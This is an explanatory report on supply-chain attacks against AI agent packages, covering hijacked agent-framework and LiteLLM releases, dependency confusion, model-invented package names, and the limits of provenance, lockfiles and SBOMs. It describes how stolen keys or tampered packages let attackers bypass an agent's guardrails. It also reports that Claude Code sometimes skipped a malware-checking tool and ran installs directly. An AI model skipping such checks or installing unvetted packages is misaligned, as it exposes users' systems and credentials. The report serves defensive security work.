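Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* puts the end of the exposure at roughly 21:20 UTC. Read's (2026) analysis for the security company Wiz, *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, found both versions gone by 21:30. These times are compatible, and the exposure lasted under an hour.

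Several signs indicate that the attacker bypassed Microsoft's normal build:

- The repository had no tag or release for version 1.26.1, and its main branch did not contain the malicious code.
- Microsoft had published every release from 1.20.0 to 1.26.0 as both a wheel and a source archive, but the malicious releases were wheels only.
- Microsoft normally released the framework's core package under the same version number at the same time. The malicious 1.26.1 arrived alone and still depended on core version 1.26.0.

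Applications went on working with the genuine core package, which also helped the attacker because users had no obvious reason to investigate. The signs are clear in hindsight, but pip does not compare a release with the project's usual release practices before installing it. Users also could not tell the genuine and malicious releases apart by checking for a signed statement of origin, since SafeDep found none for 1.26.0 either.

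SafeDep also found that a PyPI account created on the day of the attack could publish to agent-framework and five related packages. The account probably uploaded the malicious versions, but PyPI does not show who uploaded a file, and nobody has explained how the account gained access. It still had that access on 18 November. None of the five related packages had received a new release since the account was created.

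This access made pinning less effective. Version 1.26.0 of agent-framework was clean, but it accepted any version below 2.0 of four of the related packages, so a developer who pinned agent-framework could still receive a malicious update to one of those four.

The root cause remains unconfirmed. Microsoft's statement of 25 November, *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* (Taylor, 2026), confirms the unauthorised uploads but does not explain how they happened. It states that the malicious code was in the published packages and not in the repository, which Microsoft had closed as a precaution. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026), published on 1 December, reported no date for reopening. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) relays an unconfirmed suggestion from The Register that someone had gained access to an administrator's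 account in Microsoft's GitHub organisation. Wiz and SafeDep found no evidence of a link to the durabletask attack in May.

The malware searched for cloud credentials, API keys and publishing tokens. It also read environment variables from up to 300 other processes, so running an agent separately from the infected program might not have protected its keys. It requested new access tokens from Azure and, in the second version, from GitHub. According to the software company JFrog, as reported by KBY Technologies, one of the Azure requests was malformed and would have failed.

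The package had about 192,000 downloads a month, or around 200 every 45 minutes if downloads were evenly spread, though nobody has published the actual number. Read found that the attacker's service for receiving stolen data had captured at most 50 requests. A single request could still contain enough credentials to compromise a company's entire cloud account.

Taylor advises anyone who installed either version to replace all exposed credentials and rebuild from a clean image. Downgrading in place is risky because, as JFrog pointed out, running pip starts Python, which triggers the malware again. Even after the malicious version is removed from PyPI, copies remain in caches, container images and companies' internal mirrors, and a later build could reinstall it from there.

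### Stolen credentials and altered safeguards

The reported payloads stole credentials. The public reports on these packages describe no release that changed an agent's refusals, made a guardrail more lenient or forged an approval. Such a case may exist elsewhere, but for now the possibility of this kind of tampering is an inference from how Python works.

In the closest reported case, which StepSecurity described in June, an attacker used a contributor's compromised account to commit configuration files for coding tools to a source repository. These files started a credential harvester, in one case as soon as a developer opened the folder in VS Code. Although the attacker used the agent's configuration to run the malware, the reported purpose was again to steal credentials.

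Attackers have good reasons to prefer stealing credentials to weakening guardrails. A stolen cloud key is useful immediately, whatever software the victim was running, and an attacker can use a stolen publishing token to spread the attack to more packages. A weakened guardrail helps only an attacker who can also reach the agent and benefit from what it does.

Credential theft can let an attacker bypass a safety control. Suppose a shop's refund tool uses a payment key stored in an environment variable, and a guardrail checks the destination of every refund. An attacker who steals the key can contact the payment service directly. No tool call reaches the dispatch layer, so the guardrail never runs and the agent's log doesn't record the request.

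The lack of reported tampering may also reflect what investigators can easily find. SafeDep's scan picked up the start-up file, the code that collected secrets and the address that received them, while FutureSearch noticed a crash. A release that made a guardrail slightly more lenient would need no start-up file or outside server, and users could easily mistake the harmful calls it let through for ordinary errors.

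## Installing the wrong package: dependency confusion and invented names

The attackers who published malicious versions of LiteLLM and agent-framework needed publishing rights to names that belonged to someone else. An unregistered name is much easier to use, because PyPI and npm let anyone with an email address upload a new package and neither reviews first uploads (Churilov, 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*). After uploading the package, the attacker only needs someone's installer to look up that name.

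### How an installer chooses between registries

Many companies keep internal code on a private registry and download everything else from a public one. A program's list of dependencies usually gives each package's name and version but not its registry, so the installer has to choose one. *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), an essay on package security, explains that how it chooses varies by tool and configuration. Installers commonly check the public registry first or take the copy with the higher version number.

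Suppose the shop keeps its refund tool in an internal package called shop-refunds, at version 1.2.0, and a stranger publishes a package with the same name on PyPI as version 99.0.0. If the shop has added its private registry to pip with the `--extra-index-url` option, pip checks both registries and installs the highest version, according to *10th February 2021* (2021), an entry on Simon Willison's blog. The shop's agent therefore gets the stranger's code at the next build. Preferring the highest version is sensible within one registry, where the same people normally publish every version of a package, but with two registries it lets a stranger replace the owner's package by choosing a higher version number.

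This is dependency confusion, which the security researcher Alex Birsan made public in February 2021. Malwarebytes' *Researcher's audacious hack demonstrates new type of supply-chain attack* (2021) reports that he used it to get into 35 technology companies, including Microsoft, Apple and PayPal, and earned $130,000 in bounties. Birsan found the internal names in leaked configuration files, error messages and public code, and his packages reported back when someone installed them. Sonatype's *PyPI and npm flooded with over 5000 dependency confusion copycats* describes the packages that followed as containing little more than proof-of-concept code, though the company had not yet analysed all of them.

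The fault lay mostly in how each company had configured its builds, so no single update could fix it. *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise*, in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of attacks, records that organisations made the changes one repository or build at a time. With pip, the fix is to name a single registry with `--index-url` rather than add an extra one. A company that also needs public packages can point pip at an internal mirror that supplies both public and private packages. But a mirror that draws on several registries can have the same flaw, so the company has to specify which package names it may fetch from outside.

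### PyTorch's nightly builds, December 2022

PyTorch is a widely used machine-learning library whose developers publish a test version every night. The nightly version depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch hosted on its own index. Someone registered a package under the same name on PyPI, and from 25 to 30 December 2022, pip installed that package instead of PyTorch's when people installed the nightly version on Linux.

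The false package collected environment variables, SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, and sent them to an outside server. According to PyTorch, this happened only when a program imported the package, which PyTorch does not do by default. Fewer computers therefore probably had data stolen than installed the package. The stable releases were unaffected.

PyTorch's developers learned of the package on 30 December. They withdrew the affected nightly versions, renamed the dependency pytorch-triton, and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat. Registering a dummy package is a crude way to reserve a name, but PyPI has no private namespaces that would reserve a group of names at once.

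Wiz's *PyTorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022) records that the package's creator denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. Outsiders can't easily check these claims. Even if they are true, private keys had left their owners' computers, so the incident was more than a harmless demonstration.

### Reserved names and the campaigns of 2026

npm does have namespaces, called scopes. A package called @shop/refunds belongs to the scope @shop, and only accounts with rights to that scope can publish in it. This protects a company only if it owns the scope on the public registry as well as using it internally.

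Microsoft's *33 malicious npm packages abuse dependency confusion profile developer environments* (2026) describes an attack that exploited that gap. On 28 and 29 May, three accounts, which Microsoft attributes to one operator, published packages under nine scopes that imitated companies' internal ones. Several names referred to internal AI systems, including two for AI agents and one for a language model. Many packages had the version number 100.100.100. The title's count of 33 covers only the first day, and Microsoft's full list has 45.

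During installation, these packages ran a script that downloaded a program to collect details of the computer, including its environment variables. Microsoft considers this reconnaissance for a later attack, but does not name any company that installed the packages. One of the accounts had published an earlier version of one package in 2024, labelled as bug-bounty testing, so an apparently harmless test can precede an attack by years.

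Sonatype's *Inside a 176-Package npm Campaign Built to Beat Your Internal Dependencies* describes a similar campaign, in which many packages had the version number 99.99.99. The two campaigns may overlap, so adding their package counts could overstate the total.

Microsoft recommends configuring npm so that each internal scope resolves only to the private registry. If that registry is unavailable, installation fails instead of falling back to the public one. Microsoft also recommends disabling installation scripts. That would have stopped these packages from running code during installation, but it would not have stopped torchtriton, whose code ran on import.

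No public report seems to describe dependency confusion putting malware into a working agent through its orchestration framework. The closest case involving an agent product followed the accidental release of Claude Code's source code around the end of March 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an account called pacifier136 registered five of Claude Code's internal package names on npm. The packages were empty, but a researcher warned that their owner could add malware later. An update to the article says Anthropic appears to have reserved the names itself as a precaution.

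### Package names that models invent

Birsan had to search for names that companies already used. Language models give attackers another source of names, because they sometimes write code that requires a nonexistent package. Normally the installation fails and the developer looks for an alternative. If an attacker has already registered the name, the installation succeeds and runs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

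*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, was the first large measurement of invented package names. The researchers gave 16 models questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and tasks based on descriptions of popular packages. They took package names from install commands in the resulting code, and also asked each model which packages the code or the task required. They counted any name missing from the January 2024 lists of PyPI and npm packages as invented.

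Churilov put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. In November, Churilov checked the suspicious package names against the live registries. The check corrected earlier versions of the paper, which had counted some real packages as invented.

| | Spracklen and colleagues | Churilov |
|---|---|---|
| Code samples | 576,000 | 199,840 |
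| Share of package mentions that were invented | 5.2% for commercial models, 21.7% for open models | 3.6% to 5.0%, depending on the model |
| Lowest rate for one model | 3.59% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Language with the higher rate | JavaScript | Python |
| Overlap between models | 81% of invented names came from only one model | All five models invented the same 104 names |

The two sets of results are only roughly comparable, because Churilov took names only from install commands and import statements, while most of the earlier names came from asking the models. Taken at face value, the best rate hardly changed in two years, and the open model in the newer group caught up with the commercial ones. Stronger models have appeared since April, and an agent that can search a registry before answering should do better than a model answering from memory.

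Small models still invent package names much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters. Retrieval, which adds reference material to the prompt, reduced the rate to 11.5%. Retraining can reduce it further but can also weaken coding performance. Spracklen and colleagues cut one DeepSeek model's rate from 16.1% to 2.7%, but its score on a coding test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%.

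An invented name is useful to an attacker only if a model produces it again for someone else. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times. The same name came back every time for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. Names shared by all five models in Churilov's study are even more useful to an attacker, because registering one could reach users of four companies' models.

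Registry rules already block some of these names. After Churilov disclosed an earlier list, PyPI's security team found that the registry's banned names and spelling rules left only 41 of the more than 100 PyPI names open to registration. The security company Socket judged that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 npm names. Four of the other six were in a scope belonging to the organisation behind Ember, a web framework.

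### Who registers the invented names

Within about six months, 25 of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's data were registered. One was an npm package containing malware, and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, so more could be malicious.

At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the experiment, and the registries had since removed it. This is weaker evidence of slopsquatting than it sounds, because more than half of the 104 shared names differ by a single character from a real package. An attacker might choose such a name to catch human typing errors without consulting a model.

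The motive is similarly unclear for unused-imports, a malicious npm package. A model could easily produce that name by shortening the name of the genuine package, eslint-plugin-unused-imports. Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*, reports that the malicious package still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026, but acknowledges that nobody can prove why the attacker chose the name. Particle.news' *'PhantomRaven' Campaign Exploits npm With 126 Credential-Stealing Packages* attributes a larger campaign to slopsquatting, but it is only an aggregator's summary of a security company's research.

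The list of shared invented names was public by mistake from 30 April to 7 November, which let Churilov test whether publishing such names attracts attackers. One of the 104 published names was registered, as were 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% in each group. The groups were too small to detect less than roughly a tenfold increase, so the result is only mildly reassuring.

Checking that a package exists is therefore a poor defence, because an attacker can register the name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half the wrong names from small local models already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI. Some of its prompts were designed to elicit wrong names, so that share may not apply to ordinary work. Durnas recommends checking who published a package and when, instead of relying on its name or download count.

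Invented names could also make dependency confusion easier. *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* suggests that a model trained on leaked company code might reveal the names of internal packages, so an attacker wouldn't have to search for them as Birsan did. The essay calls this speculative and cites no real case.

### When the agent runs the installer

A developer who copies an install command can notice a strange package name. When an agent installs packages itself, the model supplies the name as an argument in a tool call, so its choice determines whose code runs. *Package security problems for AI agents* (2026) points out that nobody looks at the name before installation. Refusal training helps little because installing a library is an ordinary part of programming, and the model has no reason to decline.

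In January 2026, Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, found an invented package name, react-codeshift, spreading through skill files, which tell coding agents how to do particular tasks. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces the name to a set of skill files written by a model. The name apparently combined those of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. People copied the files into 237 GitHub repositories, although the package had never existed.

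Eriksen registered the name with a harmless package. After an initial burst of downloads from mirrors and scanners, it got between one and four a day. Eriksen attributes these daily downloads to agents following the instructions, which is plausible, but download counts don't identify who ran a command. An earlier experiment shows that people make the same mistake. Durnas reports that the researcher Bar Lanyado uploaded an empty package called huggingface-cli, a name that models often invented, and recorded more than 30,000 downloads in three months.

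Even a correct name is safe only if the installer looks it up in the right registry. Amazon's AgentCore SDK for Python has a function that installs packages into a managed sandbox. The function checked package names against a blocklist, then inserted them into a pip command. AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), published on 17 June, explains that the blocklist was incomplete, so a crafted name could add options to the command. One option could make pip download packages from an attacker's server, where any familiar name could install malicious code. Another could expose files in the sandbox.

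Version 1.6.1 fixed that flaw. Five weeks later, AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) disclosed a second flaw in the same function. This one let an authenticated user run arbitrary commands in the sandbox and affected every version before 1.18.1, so a team that had installed only the June fix was still vulnerable. According to both bulletins, the effects are limited to the sandbox, but a sandbox may contain the data the agent is working on.

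In its June bulletin, AWS advised teams that could not upgrade to use a fixed list of approved package names. In its July bulletin, it instead advised them not to pass model-generated input to the function, or to check dynamic names against PyPI's strict naming rules. The naming check would keep extra options out of the command, but unlike a fixed list, it would accept an invented name that follows the rules.

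An approval step could allow more flexibility, but Eriksen expects most people to accept npm's installation prompt without checking it. A reviewer can't judge much from a plausible name alone, so the prompt would be more useful if it also showed the publisher, the registration date and the registry.

The check also has to run on every installation. SafeDep built a tool that agents could call to check a package for malware. SafeDep's *Why We Built a Hosted MCP Server to Stop Malicious Packages* reports that Claude Code sometimes skipped the tool and went straight to the install command. Though this is only one vendor's experience, it shows why a developer should enforce the allowlist in the installer or the internal mirror. The agent should also have no network route to the public registries, or it could install unchecked packages from them.

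## What package provenance can and cannot prove

Whoever runs an internal mirror of approved packages still has to establish that each file deserves approval. The malicious releases of LiteLLM, guardrails-ai and agent-framework had the right names and came from the right registry. Provenance is evidence of where and how a release was built, and from what source code. It could have exposed those releases, but only if the projects had published it and someone had checked it.

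Developers combine provenance with simpler practices that don't depend on knowing a package's origin:

| Practice | What the check establishes | Who checks | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockfile with hashes | The file is identical to the one recorded earlier | The user's installer | At every installation |
| Trusted publishing | The upload comes from an approved build workflow | The registry | At upload |
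| Signed attestation | Which repository and workflow produced the file | The registry, and any user who chooses to | At upload, and before installation |
| Waiting period | The release has reached a minimum age | The user's installer or mirror | When choosing a version |
| SBOM | Whether a program contains a particular component | Whoever makes, buys or runs the program | Usually after an advisory appears |

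### Lockfiles

A lockfile lists every package a program needs, including the dependencies of its dependencies, with an exact version for each package and a hash for each file. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one byte of the file changes the hash. A tool writes the lockfile when the developer chooses the packages. At each later installation, the installer downloads the listed files, recalculates their hashes and stops if any differ from those in the lockfile. The command `pip freeze` records versions but no hashes, so PyPI does not count its output as a lockfile.

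On the day of the LiteLLM attack, Bob checked a workspace that used LiteLLM only because another library, dspy, depended on it (*How uv.lock Hash Pinning Saved Us from the litellm Supply Chain Attack*, 2026). The lockfile specified an earlier version of LiteLLM, so the malicious versions were never installed. Pinning dspy alone might not have kept them out.

This protection lasts until the developer updates the lockfile. If the tool runs while a malicious release is available, it records the malicious file's hash, and every later installation uses that same file. Someone reviewing the update could catch this, but lockfiles are long. When the developer Simon Willison tried the lockfile command in pip 26.1 on two packages, it produced 519 lines.

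### Trusted publishing

Trusted publishing removes the need for a stored upload token like the one attackers took from LiteLLM's build. A maintainer first tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish the package. When that workflow runs, the build service issues a signed identity token describing the run. The registry compares this token with the maintainer's settings and, if they match, returns an upload credential. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation describes the credential as short-lived and tightly scoped.

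A stolen token may still work months later unless it is short-lived. A short lifetime offers less protection if malware is running inside the approved workflow, because the malware can get a new token whenever it needs one. According to Read, the second malicious agent-framework release requested identity tokens in GitHub workflows that had permission to create them, and some of those tokens could be exchanged for access to Azure.

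PyPI (2025) reported in its review of the year that more than 50,000 projects were using trusted publishing, and that over 20% of the files uploaded in 2025 came through it. Most uploads therefore still used other methods. The share has been growing along with the registry, where monthly uploads rose from 241,000 files in February 2024 to 377,000 in October 2025, according to a separate post (PyPI, 2025).

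In guidance from late 2025, the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, favours manual over automated publishing for security-critical libraries that have a small, trusted group of maintainers. It describes automated publishing as balanced but complex. A manual release is slower and requires someone to look after local credentials, but it prevents a compromised build workflow from publishing anything on its own.

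### Signed attestations

An attestation is a signed statement about a release, such as which repository and workflow built it. PyPI (2024) added support for attestations in November 2024 under the PEP 740 standard. It had previously allowed signatures made with PGP, an older encryption system. Trail of Bits, a security company, helped build the new system. Its paper *Attestations* (2024) lists better usability and provenance, and the registry's ability to verify the statements, among the improvements.

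The signatures use Sigstore, which spares maintainers from managing a signing key. The workflow presents an identity token like the one it uses for trusted publishing. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate that ties the signature to that workflow, and a public log keeps a record. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that defines what a provenance statement should contain and how far a user can rely on it. According to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, a SLSA statement includes the repository, the exact version of the source code, details of the workflow and the date of the log entry.

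A valid signature alone is a weak test, because an attacker can create a repository and obtain a valid attestation for whatever it builds. The user also has to know which repository and workflow to expect. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* explains how Python's standard lockfile format helps by recording each file's publisher. A program can compare that record with the registry's, and a person reviewing an update can notice if the publisher has changed or is no longer listed.

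A missing attestation is useful evidence only if earlier releases had one. GitHub likewise treats it as a warning sign when a package stops using trusted publishing, since an attacker with stolen credentials may have uploaded the new release. In October 2026, GitHub introduced a package firewall that can check for this automatically before a package reaches a build server or coding agent (GitHub, 2026). The firewall is still in preview, is available only to GitHub's enterprise cloud customers and covers only npm packages.

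When Sigstore announced the general availability of attestations on PyPI in 2024, just over 5% of PyPI's 360 most popular projects were publishing them. The share is probably higher now, because the official tool for publishing from GitHub to PyPI adds attestations automatically. But it doesn't measure how many installations check an attestation, and there seems to be no public count of that. snarky.ca assumes that some users will have to do the check by hand.

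### The costs and benefits of a seven-day wait

A waiting period makes the installer ignore any release younger than a set age, which gives researchers and registry staff time to find malware. PyPI's guidance uses three days as an example. Both uv and pip support such a setting, and applying it to the whole computer also covers installations that a developer or agent starts without thinking.

With a seven-day wait, the installer would have skipped both malicious agent-framework releases, because they were available for about 55 minutes in total. Without the wait, a server that rebuilds once a day at a random time has a 55 in 1,440 chance, or about 4%, of rebuilding during that period. With 20 independent rebuilds at random times each day, the chance that at least one falls in the period is 1 − (1 − 55/1,440)²⁰, or about 54%.

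Now suppose the framework's developers disclose a serious flaw and release the fix on Monday morning, and attackers begin using the flaw on Tuesday morning. The server that rebuilds every night would normally install the fix on Monday night, before the attacks start. With a seven-day wait, it can't install the fix until the following Monday night, leaving it open to attack for nearly seven days. For a public server that rebuilds once a day, an unconditional seven-day wait could easily do more harm than good.

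Waiting periods for new releases usually exempt security updates. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose dependency updates, do this by default, according to PyPI. The exemption works only if someone has identified the release as a security fix. If a vendor repairs a flaw without publishing an advisory, as Cloudflare reportedly did, these tools delay the fix like any other update.

The exception should also name the exact fixed version. If it allows the newest release, an attacker could publish a malicious version shortly after a genuine fix and bypass the wait. PyPI gives a pip command that names one version but lifts the wait for every package it installs, so the dependencies still need a lockfile.

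A shorter wait would keep much of the benefit. PyPI received more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and closed 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. These times probably start with the report, so they exclude the time before anyone noticed the malware. They also cover all malware on PyPI, most of which is in new packages rather than hijacked releases of popular libraries. Even so, a three-day wait would have avoided all three attacks on agent packages. It would also have avoided a malicious release of telnyx, part of the same campaign as the LiteLLM attack, which stayed on PyPI for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

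Waiting to install a new release works partly because other people install it sooner. FutureSearch found the LiteLLM malware only because someone's computer had installed it and crashed. If every user had waited a week, that discovery might have come a week later. Automated scanning reduces this dependence on early victims. For example, SafeDep flagged agent-framework after 22 minutes.

### The practices against three incidents

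The table below applies each practice to the three attacks on agent packages. Attestations have two rows because their value depends on what the project had published before the attack.

| Practice | LiteLLM | guardrails-ai | agent-framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockfile written before the attack | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it |
| Seven-day wait | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it |
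| Trusted publishing | Would have limited it | Unknown | Unknown |
| Checking attestations, given what the project then published | Would not have helped | Unknown | Would not have helped |
| Checking attestations, if every earlier release had one | Would have revealed it | Would have revealed it | Would probably have revealed it |
| Complete SBOM for each system | Would have revealed it afterwards | Would have revealed it afterwards | Would have revealed it afterwards |

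The first two rows apply to users who already had the practice in place. Each attack used a new version number, so an existing lockfile would have excluded it. A lockfile also closes the gap in agent-framework's own pinning, which allowed newer versions of four related packages. The waiting period's effect is least certain for guardrails-ai, because its exact removal time is not public. However, SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) lists the project as quarantined in an update from about 03:05 UTC on 12 May, roughly two hours after the upload.

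Trusted publishing would have deprived LiteLLM's attackers of the long-lived token they used. It might not have stopped them, because the compromised scanner shared an environment with the publishing step and could perhaps have taken a short-lived credential during a build. The other two entries are unknown because nobody has established how the attackers gained permission to publish. SafeDep found that the guardrails-ai attacker had not triggered the project's release workflow, but did not establish whose credentials the attacker used. With agent-framework, a new account had permission to publish, and adopting trusted publishing would not necessarily have removed its ability to upload files directly.

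LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing only after the attack. PyPI's attestations require trusted publishing, so the project's earlier releases presumably had none, and a missing attestation on the malicious versions would not have stood out. SafeDep found no attestation on the last genuine agent-framework release either. If these projects had attested every release, a direct upload would have lacked the usual attestation, and an installer that required one would have rejected it. The agent-framework entry includes "probably" because Read infers the direct upload from the release's unusual contents, and nobody has confirmed it.

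Some of these signs were visible without any signatures. After a similar attack on the JavaScript library Axios, Willison (2026) noted that neither the malicious Axios releases nor LiteLLM's had a matching release on GitHub, and suggested this mismatch as a rule of thumb for spotting suspicious packages.

An SBOM would have helped only after the malware had run. A team that kept one for each system could have searched for the malicious version numbers as soon as a researcher published them. To be useful, an SBOM has to list what a system actually installed, including indirect dependencies. The SBOM for a company's agent would not have included the plugin that downloaded LiteLLM to a developer's code editor.

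Waiting before installing new releases and installing from a lockfile would each have worked in every case. Users can do both without the project's cooperation, but neither practice establishes where a package came from. They would have worked partly because PyPI removed all three malicious releases within hours. A better-hidden release that survived for a month would have outlasted the wait and entered many lockfiles.

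### Malicious releases with valid provenance

On 11 May 2026, hours before the guardrails-ai upload, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, as InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports. TanStack used trusted publishing, and the attacker did not need a stored npm token.

The maintainers' account, republished as traeai's *Postmortem*, traces the attack to a code change that an outsider proposed. One of TanStack's automated workflows ran the proposed code with access to a cache that the release workflow also used, and the code left malicious files there. When a maintainer later merged an unrelated change, the release workflow restored and ran those files, which took the workflow's identity token and used it to publish directly to npm.

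SafeDep initially inferred that the attacker held stolen GitHub and npm credentials. The maintainers found no evidence of stolen npm credentials, and their explanation of the uploads does not require them.

The maintainers confirm that npm accepted the releases under the trusted-publishing settings for TanStack's genuine release workflow, but do not discuss attestations. According to SLSA (2026), the malicious releases carried cryptographically valid attestations that named the correct repository, workflow and branch. A user who compared them with the expected publisher would have found nothing wrong, because TanStack's workflow had built and published the packages, though it had also run the attacker's code.

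The SLSA project disputes reports that these attestations met its Build Level 3. npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and authenticated provenance. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build cannot alter another's cache or reach the signing credentials. The project has an interest in defending its framework, but the maintainers' account supports its argument, because the attack depended on a shared cache and a token that build code could read.

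A better-isolated build service would have blocked this route but would not have made the code trustworthy. If an attacker persuades a maintainer to merge malicious code, even a Level 3 service will build it as written and produce a correct attestation. SLSA therefore has a separate track for evidence about the source, such as whether a change received the required review.

Independent rebuilding would have been a better test of the TanStack releases. Another party builds the same source code on its own computers and compares the result with the published package. The malicious files came from the cache, not from TanStack's source, so a clean rebuild should have differed from the published package. The comparison requires a reproducible build, meaning the same source always produces the same output.

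Another, simpler warning sign was that both workflow runs that published malicious packages failed. The malware broke TanStack's tests, so the normal publishing step never ran. According to SLSA, an alert for packages published by failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes. Instead, an outside researcher reported it, and the maintainers acknowledged that they had no alerts of their own. They also said that malware that didn't break the tests could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

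Similar attacks followed. On 1 June, an attacker used a compromised maintainer account to publish malicious versions of more than 30 Red Hat packages on npm. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* explains that the attacker put a counterfeit release workflow on short-lived branches of the repository, leaving the protected main branch untouched. The packages had valid SLSA provenance, and npm accepted them. A user who required every release to come from the main branch might have caught these packages, because provenance can record the branch, but the same rule would have accepted TanStack's malicious releases. In September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another compromised npm package with valid provenance.

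The TanStack maintainers pointed out that once they had configured trusted publishing, any code in the release workflow could publish a version without a person reviewing it. npm now offers staged publishing, in which the workflow submits a version and a maintainer has to approve it. According to npm's documentation, staged publishing is the default for trusted-publishing configurations made after 3 September 2026, though a maintainer can also allow direct publishing. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) adds that a maintainer can approve a staged package only after a malware scan.

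Staging would have given TanStack's maintainers a chance to notice unexpected releases, but it doesn't remove every risk from automated credentials. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) describes a stored token that can submit releases for approval but not publish them. The token can still change which existing version users receive under a label such as "latest". npm aims to end direct publishing with tokens that bypass two-factor authentication in January 2027.

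### A repository name that changed hands

In October 2026, Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in how npm identified trusted publishers. A maintainer's settings recorded the approved repository by name. GitHub also gives each repository a permanent number, which appears in the identity token, but npm did not check that number until the repository had published its first release of the package.

If a maintainer set up trusted publishing and then renamed, moved or deleted the repository before publishing that way, the old name could become available. Anyone who registered it could then publish the maintainer's package. Zorz reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) that Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined monthly downloads. The researchers tested the whole attack, but only on their own package and repositories.

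A release published this way would also have a valid attestation. The attestation would name the attacker's repository, which had the same name as the one the maintainer had approved. A user who compared only the names would miss the change of owner, which could be detected only from the permanent number.

Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced its fix on 2 October. A new trusted-publishing configuration now expires unless the maintainer uses it to publish within 48 hours. The first successful release ties the configuration to the repository's "immutable identity", according to npm documentation cited in The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). It is unknown whether anyone exploited the flaw before the fix.

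Automated installation could make such a hijack spread faster. Bloom, which sells security products for this problem, monitored dozens of organisations and estimates that coding agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and close to 350 on a developer's, excluding dependencies. Its customers may not be typical, but at that rate nobody is likely to check each package's publisher by hand.

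### What an SBOM leaves out

Even a perfect list of packages reveals little about an agent's behaviour. For example, if the developer of the shop's support agent removes the refund tool from LangChain's approval list, refunds go through without a person's review. The software bill of materials (SBOM) stays the same because no package has changed.

The same applies to a rewritten system prompt, a looser guardrail threshold or a new tool description. Some of these parts may not exist at build time. An agent that uses MCP can receive tool descriptions from a server while it runs, and a provider may update a model without changing the name the developer's code uses. These details can matter more to a safety review than the version of a PDF library.

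The two main SBOM formats have begun to cover AI. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, added machine-learning components in 2023, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added profiles for AI and datasets in 2024. Both can describe a model's type, training data and known limitations. These additions were designed mainly for models and data, however, and a list of tools that need approval doesn't fit neatly into either format. A developer can add custom fields, but another company's software may not be able to interpret them.

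Developers can supplement package provenance by storing the prompts, tool descriptions, model identifiers and guardrail settings with each release and recording their hashes. After an incident, investigators can then establish which configuration was in use. A change in the approval list's hash shows that someone edited the list, but a person or test still has to determine whether the edit made the agent less safe. For a hosted model, the developer can record only the identifier the provider supplies, because the weights are not available to hash.

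### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of hardware and software products, makes some of this record-keeping compulsory. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. An incident can count as severe if it could introduce malicious code into a product or a user's systems, so a hijacked release of a commercial agent product would probably qualify.

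From 11 December 2027, when the law's main requirements begin to apply, manufacturers will have to produce an SBOM and exercise due diligence when they build other people's components, including open-source ones, into a product. The law exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially and places lighter duties on foundations and similar organisations that support it. A company that sells a product built on a free framework therefore can't rely on the framework's volunteers to meet its obligations.

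The SBOM must be machine-readable, but it only has to cover top-level dependencies, and the manufacturer doesn't have to publish it. That minimum would be of little use in an attack like the one on LiteLLM, because an SBOM for Bob's workspace could have listed dspy and omitted LiteLLM.

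## Auditing an assembled agent

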